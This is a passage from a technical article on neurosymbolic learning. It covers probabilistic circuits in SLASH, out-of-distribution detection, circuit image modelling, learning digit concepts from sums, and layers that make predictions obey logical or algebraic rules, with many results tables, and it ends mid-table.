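In the same 2021 study, Skryagin and colleagues tested whether the circuit has a compensating advantage when images are incomplete. They removed between 50% and 97% of the pixels from each image, then trained both SLASH with a circuit and DeepProbLog with its usual network on the damaged images. The table shows the percentage of digits each system classified correctly, with the standard deviation over five runs.

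| Pixels missing | SLASH with a circuit | DeepProbLog with a network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.67 ± 0.12 | 97.73 ± 0.12 |
| 80% | 96.72 ± 0.05 | 76.07 ± 18.38 |
| 90% | 94.85 ± 0.38 | 69.15 ± 29.15 |
| 97% | 82.57 ± 4.66 | 32.46 ± 22.48 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with 97% of them missing, the circuit had about 24 left and still classified more than 80% of digits correctly. This is a remarkable result for the circuit but much weaker evidence against neural networks, because DeepProbLog received the missing pixels as background, which is the same mistake as filling in pixel two as "off". Its network therefore could not distinguish a deleted part of a stroke from real background.

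The large standard deviations also suggest a problem with training. With 90% of the pixels missing, DeepProbLog's accuracy averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 29 points, so some runs must have gone far better than others. In the bad runs, the network may never have learned to read digits from the sums. The average would then reflect both how often training failed and how much missing pixels hurt a properly trained network.

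A fairer baseline would give the network a second input that marks which pixels are missing, and would train it on many different patterns of missing pixels. The network should also run inside SLASH, so that the two systems differ only in the perception module. A second control would be the same circuit with the missing pixels filled in as background. Any loss of accuracy compared with the original circuit would then come from not marginalising over the missing pixels.

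The circuit classified 97.67% of digits correctly with half the pixels missing but only 95.39% on intact images, which is surprising because removing information should not make digits easier to classify. Perhaps deleting pixels during training kept the circuit from fitting accidental details of the training images. If so, part of its deficit on intact images comes from its training and could be fixed.

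### Certainty about unfamiliar images

Since a circuit also gives the probability of the image itself, it should be able to detect unfamiliar images. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) write in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* that researchers generally assumed circuits avoid the overconfidence of neural networks. To test this, they trained a circuit to classify the digits in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and then showed it pictures of objects and scenes from three other collections.

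The warning signal was the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the circuit spreads probability over many digits and low when it assigns most of it to one. With a threshold that accepted 95% of house numbers, the circuit flagged only 24% of the images in LSUN, a collection of scenes, and confidently classified the rest as digits.

The way a circuit calculates class probabilities helps explain this. Suppose a picture of a bedroom has probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ among images of a 3, 10⁻⁵¹⁰ among images of an 8, and even less among images of the other digits. The picture looks like none of the digits, but if they are equally common, dividing by the total gives "3" a probability of almost 1. After the division, the class probabilities no longer show that the image is strange.

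Ventola and colleagues instead argue that ordinary circuits are overconfident because they do not represent uncertainty about their own parameters. Their remedy, *tractable dropout inference*, adapts Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network many times with random connections switched off and measures how much the answers vary. For a circuit, their method calculates the mean and variance directly in a single pass.

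The sum node from the missing-pixel example adds 0.45 and 0.20. If each connection drops out independently with probability 0.1, the mean is 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.45² + 0.20²), or about 0.022, giving a standard deviation of about 0.15. Listing the four combinations of working and dropped connections gives the same values. Further up the circuit, the formulas also include the variances of the nodes below. The method is not exact for circuits whose branches share parts, because it has to bound or ignore the covariance between those branches. The mean and variance of the class probabilities are also approximations, because these probabilities are ratios of uncertain quantities.

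Ventola and colleagues scored each detector by the area under a curve that shows how many unfamiliar images the detector flags at each threshold. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit, tractable dropout | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit, 100 dropout runs | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Fully connected network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
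| Fully connected network, 100 dropout runs | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| LeNet | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet, 100 dropout runs | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

Tractable dropout more than doubled the circuit's scores and came close to the results of 100 random runs with far less computation. But without dropout, the circuit did worse than a plain fully connected network, and with dropout, that network clearly beat the circuit on two of the three collections. These results therefore do not support the idea that circuits are naturally better at recognising unfamiliar images. The circuit's structure instead provides a faster way to calculate the uncertainty.

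The score also does not measure how many familiar images a detector wrongly rejects. At a middle threshold, the circuit with tractable dropout missed 10.2% of the LSUN images but also rejected 13.2% of the house numbers, a high rate of false alarms for a system in regular use. In further tests, the circuit's entropy rose as the researchers rotated MNIST digits by up to 90 degrees or corrupted the house numbers with noise, frost and other effects. Dropout did not make the circuit better at classifying the rotated digits.

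### Testing a whole batch

Using the probability of the image before the division instead can also mislead, because a model can assign a very high probability to an image that it would almost never produce. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. Yet it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. *Typicality* tests therefore check whether the probability is close to its usual value, and flag values that are too high as well as too low.

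Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared such tests with a new one that uses values computed inside the circuit. Every node computes a probability for the variables below it. The new test records these values at the leaves and sum nodes for each observation, averages them over a batch, and measures how far the averages are from those expected under the circuit's own distribution. The circuit can calculate the expected averages and their normal variation exactly, so the test doesn't need stored training data to set its alarm threshold.

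Bhumika K and colleagues trained a circuit on one class of a dataset and tested it on batches from the other classes. For example, they trained it on records of people with low incomes and tested it on records of people with high incomes. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and ran 500 trials for each pair of classes. The table gives averages over five tabular datasets. The first percentage is the share of unfamiliar batches the test detected, and the one in brackets is its false-alarm rate on new data from the training class. The kernel test compares the batch with samples drawn from the circuit.

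| Observations per batch | New test | Probability at the root only | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% (3.7%) | 9.0% (4.7%) | 2.8% (2.3%) |
| 10 | 71.6% (6.5%) | 27.6% (5.4%) | 68.1% (7.1%) |
| 100 | 98.7% (8.6%) | 54.2% (7.0%) | 97.9% (16.6%) |
| 1,000 | 100% (17.8%) | 77.4% (44.6%) | 100% (80.7%) |

With a single observation, the new test flagged unfamiliar data about as often as familiar data. Typicality, the best of the five methods for single observations, detected only 11.9% of the unfamiliar data. Tractable dropout, adapted to batches, performed almost exactly like the probability at the root. On such data, these tests would do very little to help a system decide whether to trust a single input. They are more useful for detecting changes in a whole stream of inputs.

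The 71.6% detection rate for unfamiliar batches of ten is uncertain, because the same combination of leaves and sum nodes detected 36.9% in a separate comparison of node types, also averaged over the tabular datasets. In that comparison, it detected 91.8% of batches of 100. The advantage over the kernel test also depends partly on the training data being unavailable. If they were available, the kernel test could use real samples for comparison, and its false-alarm rate should then stay much closer to 5%.

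Images are harder for the new test. On MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, it detected 41.9% of single unfamiliar images and 99.7% of batches of ten. At the full 28 × 28 pixels, detection was again almost perfect, but with batches of 1,000 the test also flagged 82.3% of familiar batches. The circuit was small, with only four *hidden states* (the alternatives that its sum nodes mix) per variable, and digits sampled from it look broken and noisy. Real digits differ from these samples, so in a sense the test was right to flag them. It can detect a mismatch between the data and the circuit, but it can't show whether the data have changed or the circuit was a poor fit from the start.

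The test can help find the cause because it shows which nodes deviate most. When a model trained on zeros was given a batch of eights, the largest deviations were in the centre of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 0 does not.

### How well circuits model images

Larger circuits do better than smaller ones, but still much worse than neural networks. The usual measure is *bits per dimension*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an image, divided by the number of colour values in the image. Lower is better, because this is roughly the number of bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each colour value, compared with 8 in an uncompressed image.

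*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) reports the best results for circuits at the time. It replaces a circuit's large weight tables with products of much sparser ones, which allows the circuit to have 16,384 hidden states. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) reports almost the same score with 512. The table compares these circuits with three neural models on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

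| Model | Type | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Quad-graph circuit (2024) | Circuit | 5.08 |
| Monarch circuit (2025) | Circuit | 4.62 |
| Shao and Liu (2026) | Circuit | 4.64 |
| RealNVP (2017) | Neural | 4.28 |
| Glow (2018) | Neural | 4.09 |
| VDM (2021) | Neural | 3.72 |

The best circuits have yet to match a 2017 neural model on images. Both of the newer circuits divide the image into patches and score each one separately, so they ignore connections between neighbouring patches. The gap is smaller on text, where *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* reports 1.57 bits per character for its circuit and at most 1.47 for a neural diffusion model. The paper suggests that circuits for images lack an equally suitable architecture.

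Making the circuit larger helps less and less. Shao and Liu doubled the number of hidden states six times, from 16 to 1,024. The first doubling improved the log-likelihood by 97 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the last by only 13.

They then measured how much information the circuits capture about the connection between one part of an image and the rest. A hidden variable with *h* states can carry at most log₂ *h* bits between two parts, which is 11 bits for 2,048 states. The trained circuits captured 3.62 bits on average, although the images contain at least 8.37 bits of this information. The circuits could therefore have captured much more than they did, which suggests that training is a large part of the problem.

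The hidden states of a probabilistic circuit must differ from one another to be useful. Shao and Liu prove that if all the states start out identical, standard training methods update them identically, so they stay identical. Real training starts from random differences, and some starting points work better than others. Shao and Liu could pick promising ones early by measuring, after two passes through the data, how sharply each image favours particular states. Together with a better choice of circuit structure, this lowered the score from 4.648 to 4.637 bits per dimension, which closes about 3% of the gap to RealNVP.

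The third kind of predicate in SLASH avoids some of this difficulty, because the circuit only models the features that a network extracts. In the version that Skryagin and colleagues built to recognise objects, each circuit models 32 features per object instead of thousands of colour values. However, such a circuit can sum out missing features but not missing pixels, because the network needs a value for every pixel to compute any features. The results of the missing-pixel experiment therefore don't carry over to this design.

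## Training the network from final answers

Before training, the perception module's probabilities are close to random. In MNIST addition the digits have no labels, so the module has to learn to recognise them from the sums alone.

In the small example with the digits 0, 1 and 2, the network gave image one the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and image two (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the label was the sum, 2. The three pairs of digits that add up to 2 (0 and 2, 1 and 1, 2 and 0) had probabilities of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.18, for a total of 0.35. Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of this total, which makes the known answer more probable.

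### From the sum to the network's weights

Suppose image two's probabilities stay fixed. If image one is a 0, image two must be a 2, which has probability 0.1. If image one is a 1, image two must be a 1 (0.3), and if image one is a 2, image two must be a 0 (0.6). The derivatives of P(sum = 2) with respect to image one's three probabilities are therefore 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Dividing them by P(sum = 2), which is 0.35, gives the derivatives of log P(sum = 2).

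| Image one | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Derivative of log P | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| Probability given that the sum is 2 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Push on the network's score | −0.14 | −0.07 | +0.21 |

All three derivatives are positive, but the probabilities can't all rise because the softmax makes them add up to 1. Passing the derivatives back through the softmax gives the derivative for each digit's score, which is the digit's probability given the sum (its *posterior* probability) minus the probability the network gave it. For image one, the network gave the digit 2 a probability of 0.30, but its posterior probability is 0.51, so training raises the score for 2.

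From there, training works as in any other neural network. DeepProbLog, by Manhaeve and colleagues, multiplies three rates: how fast the loss changes with the answer's probability, how fast that probability changes with each digit probability, and how fast the digit probability changes with each weight. It adds up these products over the possible digits and over both images, since the same network reads both images.

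Some sums are much more informative than others. Suppose an untrained network gives all ten digits a probability of 0.1. A sum of 9 has ten explanations, one for each digit the first image could show, so the posterior probabilities are also 0.1 and training on that sum doesn't change the network's scores. A sum of 0 strongly raises the score for 0 because its only explanation is that both digits are 0, but only one pair in a hundred has that sum.

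*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) describes how a network can use what it learns from such examples to learn other digits. A network that has learned to recognise 0 from 0 + 0 = 0 can use 0 + 1 = 1 to identify the 1, and so on up to 9. This works only if the network already treats images of the same digit alike, which is one reason to pretrain it.

### How early mistakes reinforce themselves

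Now suppose both images in the example show a 1. The network's first choice for image one was right, but the update lowers its score for 1 and raises its score for 2. If we repeat the update on this pair alone, adding the full push to the scores each time, the posterior probability of "2 and 0" rises from 0.51 to 0.54 and then 0.57. Image two's score for 0 falls in the first two steps but rises in the third, as the wrong explanation becomes more probable.

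*Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (2023) proves a "winner-take-all" theorem for a related case, in which one softmax covers all the possible outputs and the label allows several of them. Training pushes up each allowed output in proportion to its current probability. If a network scored the nine digit pairs directly, for example, the three explanations would get pushes of 0.04, 0.28 and 0.33. The output that starts ahead gains the most and eventually takes all the probability. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) points out that this output is often ahead only because of random initialisation, and proposes a different parameterisation to prevent the effect. The theorem covers only a single linear layer followed by a softmax, although experiments show the same tendency in deep networks.

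MNIST addition partly protects against learning to misread digits, because the same network has to fit thousands of pairs. A network that reads 1s as 2s will get the sum of 0 and 1 wrong, and training on that pair pushes it away from the misreading. The risk is greatest early in training and on tasks where few examples contradict a wrong reading.

### SLASH's two-part loss

SLASH must also train probabilistic circuits, so Skryagin and colleagues add a second part to the loss. The first part, the *entailment loss*, falls as the known answer becomes more probable. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the data, which falls as the module gives the training images a higher probability. It trains a circuit to model the images without labels. This could help the circuit separate the 3s from the 8s, but it can learn which group is which only from the sums.

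For the entailment loss, SLASH uses a gradient from NeurASP. For each digit, it adds the contributions of solutions that use that digit and subtracts those of solutions that use another digit in the same place. A solution's contribution is its probability divided by the probability of the digit it uses there. The total is then divided by the probability of the answer. For a 2 in image one, this gives (0.6 − 0.1 − 0.3) / 0.35, or about 0.57. The values for 1 and 0 are −1.14 and −2.29, although the plain derivatives were all positive.

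Each of these values is twice the plain derivative minus the same constant, 2.86. A softmax cancels any constant that applies to all the digits, so passing the values back as ordinary derivatives would only double the update. SLASH instead uses them to weight the logarithms of the module's probabilities, where the constant does affect the update. The exact gradient would use the posterior probabilities 0.06, 0.43 and 0.51 as weights. With SLASH's weights and a softmax classifier, the pushes on the scores are −1.71, +0.29 and +1.43, so the score for 1 rises, whereas the exact gradient would lower it slightly.

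Skryagin and colleagues prove that as the module becomes certain, SLASH's gradient approaches +1 for the chosen value and −1 for every other value. The ordinary gradient on the scores would fall to zero at that point, but SLASH's does not. This seems to do little harm on addition, judging by SLASH's high accuracy with a neural classifier, but it means that SLASH and DeepProbLog can learn differently from the same rule and network.

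### Training without a differentiable reasoner

To compute the gradient for the network's scores, the system needs only the posterior probabilities, however it obtains them. *EM-NeSy* builds on this with *expectation maximisation*, a standard method for models with hidden variables. In the expectation step, the reasoner computes the posterior probabilities of the concepts given the answer. In the maximisation step, the network trains on these probabilities as labels. For image one, the label would be "0 with probability 0.06, 1 with 0.43, 2 with 0.51". The paper proves that with exact posteriors the network receives the same gradient as in ordinary training. The reasoner can therefore be any program that returns posterior probabilities, even one that isn't differentiable.

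This gains nothing when the rule has already been compiled into a circuit, because a backward pass through the circuit yields the posteriors anyway. It saves time when the reasoner works in many small steps. *EM-NeSy* tested a reasoner that passes probabilities between neighbouring columns of an addition through the carry, a method that is exact for this task. The table gives accuracy on the sums and, in brackets, training time in minutes.

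| Training method | 4-digit numbers | 15-digit numbers | 100-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the reasoner | 92.2% (2.2) | 72.8% (7.9) | 11.6% (36.3) |
| Posterior probabilities as labels | 92.5% (1.3) | 74.9% (2.0) | 9.2% (8.5) |
| Only the best explanation as label | 33.4% (1.3) | 30.4% (2.4) | 0.0% (13.1) |

The first two methods are about equally accurate, as the proof predicts, and for 100-digit numbers the second cut peak memory from 91 to 36 gigabytes. The method in the third row chooses one set of labels too early. In our example, it would label the images 2 and 0 and discard the 0.43 probability of two 1s. For four-digit numbers, the standard deviation of its accuracy over five runs was 33 points, as large as the average accuracy itself.

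*Abductive learning* is an older method that also commits to one explanation. As *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes it, the network first predicts the concepts, and a logical reasoner then checks whether they lead to the known answer. If they don't, the reasoner searches for a revision that does, and the network trains on the revised labels. In the example, the network's first predictions are 1 and 0, which add up to 1 instead of 2. Changing a single digit gives either two 1s or a 2 and a 0, so choosing the revision with the fewest changes leaves a tie. The network's probabilities would break the tie in favour of 2 and 0.

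He and Li prove that a network that fully minimises either the probabilistic or the abductive objective will produce concepts consistent with the answers, but the two objectives may behave very differently during training. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* describes how a wrong revision can train the network to make the same mistake again, and addresses this by managing the size and structure of the set of candidate explanations. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (2026) also prunes the candidates, using the network's internal representations of the inputs. Exact posteriors don't remove the problem entirely. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) studies when one of several valid explanations comes to dominate training even though every update is exact.

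### How much data the rule saves

In the 2018 study, DeepProbLog outperformed the plain network within a few thousand training steps. The extended 2019 study varied the number of training examples. Its purely neural baseline had a separate stack of convolutional layers for each image, so it did not have to learn that the input consisted of two images. The table gives accuracy on test sums, with the standard deviation across runs.

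| Training sums | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5 ± 0.5% | 97.2 ± 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 78.3 ± 2.1% | 92.2 ± 1.6% |
| 300 | 23.6 ± 1.8% | 67.2 ± 25.1% |

DeepProbLog did almost as well with 3,000 training sums as the plain network did with 30,000, so here the rule helped roughly as much as a tenfold increase in data. With 300 training sums, the plain network has an average of only three examples of each of the hundred digit pairs.

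The rule also helped when some of the answers were wrong. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 60% of the training sums with random numbers. The plain network's accuracy fell to 52.7%, but DeepProbLog still reached 92.9%. They then changed the program to allow for the possibility that a sum is random, with the probability learned during training. When 80% of the sums were random, this version reached 73.2%, compared with 46.4% for the original program and 8.8% for the plain network. It estimated the share of random sums at 80.3%.

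A more recent comparison, *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025), used a stronger baseline. It tested two systems with the same image network. One used two further neural layers to turn the network's output into an answer, and the other used a Scallop program. The tasks were adding three digits and counting how many of three digits are a 3 or a 4.

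| Share of training data | Sum, neural | Sum, Scallop | Count, neural | Count, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| 25% | 93.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 100% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The advantage on sums is very large with 5% of the data and almost gone with all of it. The neural system improves abruptly between 10% and 25%, so an experiment with only one training-set size could show either a very large benefit or hardly any. For sums of two digits, the difference with full data was only 0.2 points. This suggests that part of the 3.7-point gap with 30,000 sums in the 2019 study came from a weak baseline or the way it was trained, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

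More data doesn't always close the gap. For sums of five digits, the neural system reached only 28.3% accuracy with the full training set, while Scallop reached at least 96.3%. Richards and colleagues partly blame imbalance, since very small and very large sums are rare, and conclude that rules typically reduce the data needed only on unbalanced problems like this one. But counting 3s and 4s is unbalanced too, since only about one set of five digits in 3,000 consists entirely of them, and the neural system still counted correctly 97.5% of the time. The number of possible answers probably also matters. Five digits have 46 possible sums but only six possible counts, and a network can count 3s and 4s without telling a 7 from an 8.

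Rules can also make learning harder. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Richards and colleagues had the network predict 11 concepts such as "has wheels" and used rules to infer the class. With 5% of the data, this system scored 30.1% and an ordinary classifier 41.1%. With all the data, the rule-based system was still about six points behind. The labels already name the class, so a network can learn it directly, but the rules require it to predict concepts that may not be visible, such as the wheels of an aeroplane in flight.

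Other work from 2026 also suggests that the benefits depend on the task. *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (2026) used rules mainly as an extra training signal on four image datasets. The gain was large on one and weak or negative on another, and it did not grow steadily as labels became scarcer. *Position* (2026) cites a much larger benefit on Sudoku, with 25 training examples needed instead of 216,000, but the network that needed 216,000 also had to learn the rules. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) introduces a generator of learning tasks with adjustable logical complexity to make such comparisons more systematic.

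### When training goes wrong

One sign that training has gone wrong is that the network gives every image the same concept. Manhaeve and colleagues caused this with a version of addition that has three images and no written sum. The only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third, so a network can satisfy it by reading every image as 0. Known sums prevent this, because most of them rule out two zeros.

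To keep the network from collapsing to a single digit, Manhaeve and colleagues add a penalty on its average output over a batch of images. The penalty is 1 if the network always predicts the same digit and 0 if it uses all ten equally. With a weight of 2 on this penalty, the network still collapsed. A weight of 4 worked in some runs, and 8 worked consistently. The penalty relies on the concepts being about equally common, so if nearly all the images were zeros, it would push the network away from correct predictions. Manhaeve and colleagues note that it can be dropped once training is under way.

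Large differences between runs are another sign. DeepProbLog's average of 67.2% with 300 sums has a standard deviation of 25 points, so it describes a typical run poorly. The number of failed runs would be more informative, and Manhaeve and colleagues report it for two other tasks. In one, each image shows two coins, and the label records only whether they show the same side. Two networks must each learn to read one of the coins. The researchers repeated the training 100 times, with different numbers of examples that also had a heads-or-tails label for one coin.

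| Examples with a coin label | Intended solution | Other consistent solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 100 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

With ten concept labels, the method went from usually failing to usually working, and using more than 20 brought no further improvement. In the "other" solutions, the networks may, for instance, have swapped heads and tails, which the original labels cannot rule out. Extra information helped less in the second task, a simplified poker game in which the networks learned to read cards from the chances of winning. The researchers revealed the hidden shared card in 10% of the examples, but four of ten runs still failed. Some failed because the network confused queens with aces or read both queens and kings as kings.

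Learning can also stall when a sampling method almost never draws a world that fits the answer. To address this, *EM-NeSy* gives partial credit. On Warcraft maps, where the label is the lowest-cost path, a sampled set of terrain costs earns credit for each square where its path agrees with the true one. With 50 samples per map, the method reached 98.8% on 12 × 12 maps after about seven minutes of training. On 30 × 30 maps it averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so partial credit doesn't reliably prevent failure on larger problems.

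Pretraining and a few concept labels can also be combined. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a perception module to separate and reconstruct the objects in an image, which requires no labels. They used a small number of labels to tie the module's internal variables to human concepts. They could reduce the labels to 1% and still discover complex rules from the resulting concepts. The module doesn't learn through the rules, so it avoids the feedback loop between wrong concepts and wrong explanations, but somebody has to provide the labels.

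## Making predictions obey the rules

If a rule only forbids certain combinations of outputs, designers can either add a training penalty that discourages those combinations or build the rule into every prediction, which makes them impossible.

### A penalty compared with a guarantee

Suppose a detector gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" a probability of 0.6, and the rule is that a traffic light can't be both. Under the independence assumption, there are four possible worlds:

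| World | Detector alone | After conditioning on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.48 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Green only | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The rule holds in the last three worlds, which have a total probability of 0.52, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. Adding this loss during training pushes down the scores for both colours, twice as strongly for green (−0.37) as for red (−0.18). But the loss applies only during training. If the trained detector again outputs 0.8 and 0.6 for a new image, plain thresholding will report both colours because both scores are above 0.5.

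To guarantee that its output obeys the rule, the system conditions on the rule. It sets the probability of the forbidden world to zero and divides the other three probabilities by 0.52, which gives the last column of the table. It then reports the most probable world, "red only". It never reports both colours, whatever the image. A penalty has the advantage that the network can still override a rule that turns out to be wrong.

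*Rule satisfaction* is the share of predictions that break no rule. It differs from label accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct, and from accuracy on shifted data. If all the correct answers obey the rule, accuracy can't exceed rule satisfaction, so enforcing the rule could make a network that often breaks it much more accurate. But a prediction can obey the rule and still be wrong. If the light is actually green, conditioning replaces a wrong answer that breaks the rule with a wrong answer that obeys it. A detector that always reports "neither" would be useless even though it would never break the rule.

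### The Semantic Probabilistic Layer

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* turns this conditioning step into a final layer for any neural network. The layer computes

P(labels | input) = q(labels | input) × c(labels) / Z(input)

Here the network supplies the parameters of the probabilistic circuit *q*, and the rule circuit *c* equals 1 for permitted labels and 0 for forbidden ones. *Z* is the sum of *q* × *c* over all combinations of labels. In the traffic light example, the column for the detector alone gives the values of *q*, and *Z* is 0.52. The layer stays in place during training, so the network learns to make the correct labels probable after the rule has removed the forbidden ones.

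The circuit *q* can also capture correlations that no rule requires. Suppose the detector also reports whether the nearest car has stopped. In a blurred image, red and green look equally likely, and so do a stopped car and a moving one. If the model treats the car as independent of the light, "green and stopped" is as probable as "red and stopped", although cars usually stop at red. A circuit can instead mix two equally weighted cases, a red light with a 90% chance that the car has stopped and a green light with a 10% chance. "Red and stopped" then has probability 0.45 and "green and stopped" 0.05.

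Multiplying the two circuits is efficient if they are *compatible*, which means that product nodes covering the same labels split them into the same groups. A mixture like the one above is compatible with any smooth and decomposable rule circuit, because independent labels can be split into any groups. Another version uses only the rule circuit, and the network supplies the weights for its sum nodes.

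The 2022 experiments compared this layer with ordinary networks that predict each label independently, trained either with or without semantic loss. In one task, the network had to find the shortest path through a four-by-four grid with a third of its connections missing. In another, it received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict their ranking of four more. In the third, it had to find the route across a Warcraft map with the lowest total weight.

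| Task and method | Whole output correct | Individual labels correct | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, network alone | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Grid, semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Grid, guaranteed layer | 37.6% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Sushi, network alone | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| Sushi, semantic loss | 15.0% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| Sushi, guaranteed layer | 20.8% | 72.4% | 100% |
| Warcraft, network alone | 55.0% | 97.7% | 56.9% |
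| Warcraft, semantic loss | 59.4% | 97.7% | 61.2% |
| Warcraft, guaranteed layer | 78.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

The guaranteed layer predicted the whole output correctly most often on all three tasks, but the share of correct individual labels often moved in the opposite direction. On the sushi task, semantic loss raised rule satisfaction by 67 points but lowered this share by more than three points. When two routes are plausible, a network can limit its errors by labelling each square separately, but a valid prediction must follow one route, and if that route is wrong, a whole detour is wrong.

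Satisfying the rules more often also doesn't always produce many more correct outputs. On the grid task, adding an entropy term to the semantic loss raised rule satisfaction from 75.2% to 91.6%, but the share of correct paths only rose from 28.5% to 30.1%, so most of the newly valid paths must have been incorrect.

These comparisons change two things at once, because the guaranteed layer both enforces the rule and models correlations. A further experiment comes closer to separating these effects. It compared the layer with an earlier one designed for hierarchies of labels, where "cat" implies "animal", for example. On 11 of 12 datasets, the newer layer predicted all of an input's labels correctly more often. For images of microscopic algae, it did so 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the earlier layer. Both layers always obeyed the rules, so better rule satisfaction can't explain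 the difference. Modelling correlations probably helped, although the two systems were also trained differently.

### Rules from an ontology

Experts in fields such as medicine often record their knowledge as an *ontology*, a formal description of the classes and relations in a domain. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, compile ontologies into circuits. In their example, only artists can influence artists, so a system processing a text about the band The Smiths should never predict that a record label influenced them.

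The tests used artificial data from a random ontology with ten classes and five relations. Given a noisy description of two individuals, the system had to predict the class of each and the relations between them. The table shows results on one of four datasets, after training on 1,000 examples.

| Method | Whole output correct | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 13.4% | 29.1% |
| Semantic loss, smallest weight | 13.6% | 98.1% |
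| DeepProbLog | 3.0% | 100% |
| Guaranteed layer | 21.9% | 100% |

Semantic loss more than tripled rule satisfaction but barely changed accuracy, because every prediction that broke a rule was already wrong and the penalty mostly replaced it with another wrong prediction. DeepProbLog obeyed the rules but was much less accurate than the plain network. Lazzari and colleagues had to write its program by hand because translating an ontology into Prolog is not straightforward. Its low accuracy may therefore be due to that program or its training more than to the method itself.

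The size of the jump in rule satisfaction is uncertain. On two of the other datasets, the plain network reportedly got 6.1% and 16.4% of outputs completely right, while only 0.7% and 13.3% of its outputs obeyed the rules. That is impossible if the correct outputs obey the ontology, as they should, because the researchers generated them from the ontology's circuit. The plain network's measured rule satisfaction may therefore be too low on the first dataset too.

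On the same dataset, semantic loss no longer helped when the researchers supplied the classes and the network only had to predict the relations. About 77% of outputs obeyed the rules with or without it. The layer that guarantees outputs obey the rules still achieved 100%, and it raised the share of completely correct outputs from 14.5% to 23.1%.

The method is limited to small ontologies for now. The formula grows exponentially with the size of the ontology, and some ontologies with at most 25 classes and 25 relations did not compile within ten minutes.

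### Keeping a position inside the permitted area

Rules can also apply to continuous outputs, such as the position of a pedestrian who can't walk through buildings. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends the guaranteed layer to such cases. Its layer, PAL, accepts any combination of linear inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". PAL integrates a probability density over the permitted area instead of adding up the probabilities of permitted worlds.

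Suppose a robot is somewhere on a track from 0 to 1, with an obstacle between 0.4 and 0.6. For each image, the network outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*, which define the density *a* + *by* at position *y*. The integral of this density over the permitted parts of the track is 0.8*a* + 0.4*b*. The coefficients 0.8 and 0.4 depend only on the obstacle, so the computer can calculate them once and reuse them for every image. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 2, the integral is 0.8. PAL sets the density inside the obstacle to zero and divides the rest by 0.8.

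PAL uses more flexible polynomials and usually works in at least two dimensions. It divides the permitted area into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and integrates the polynomial exactly over each one. This took 17 seconds for a detailed campus map and was done before training.

Kurscheidt and colleagues tested PAL on the paths of people and vehicles filmed by drones at Stanford University. Their main baseline was a mixture of Gaussian distributions that ignored the map. Log-likelihood measures the probability density a model assigns to the true positions, and higher values are better. For each model, the table gives the better log-likelihood of the two sizes tested.

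| Task and scene | Log-likelihood, mixture | Log-likelihood, PAL | Mixture's probability in forbidden areas |
|---|---|---|---|
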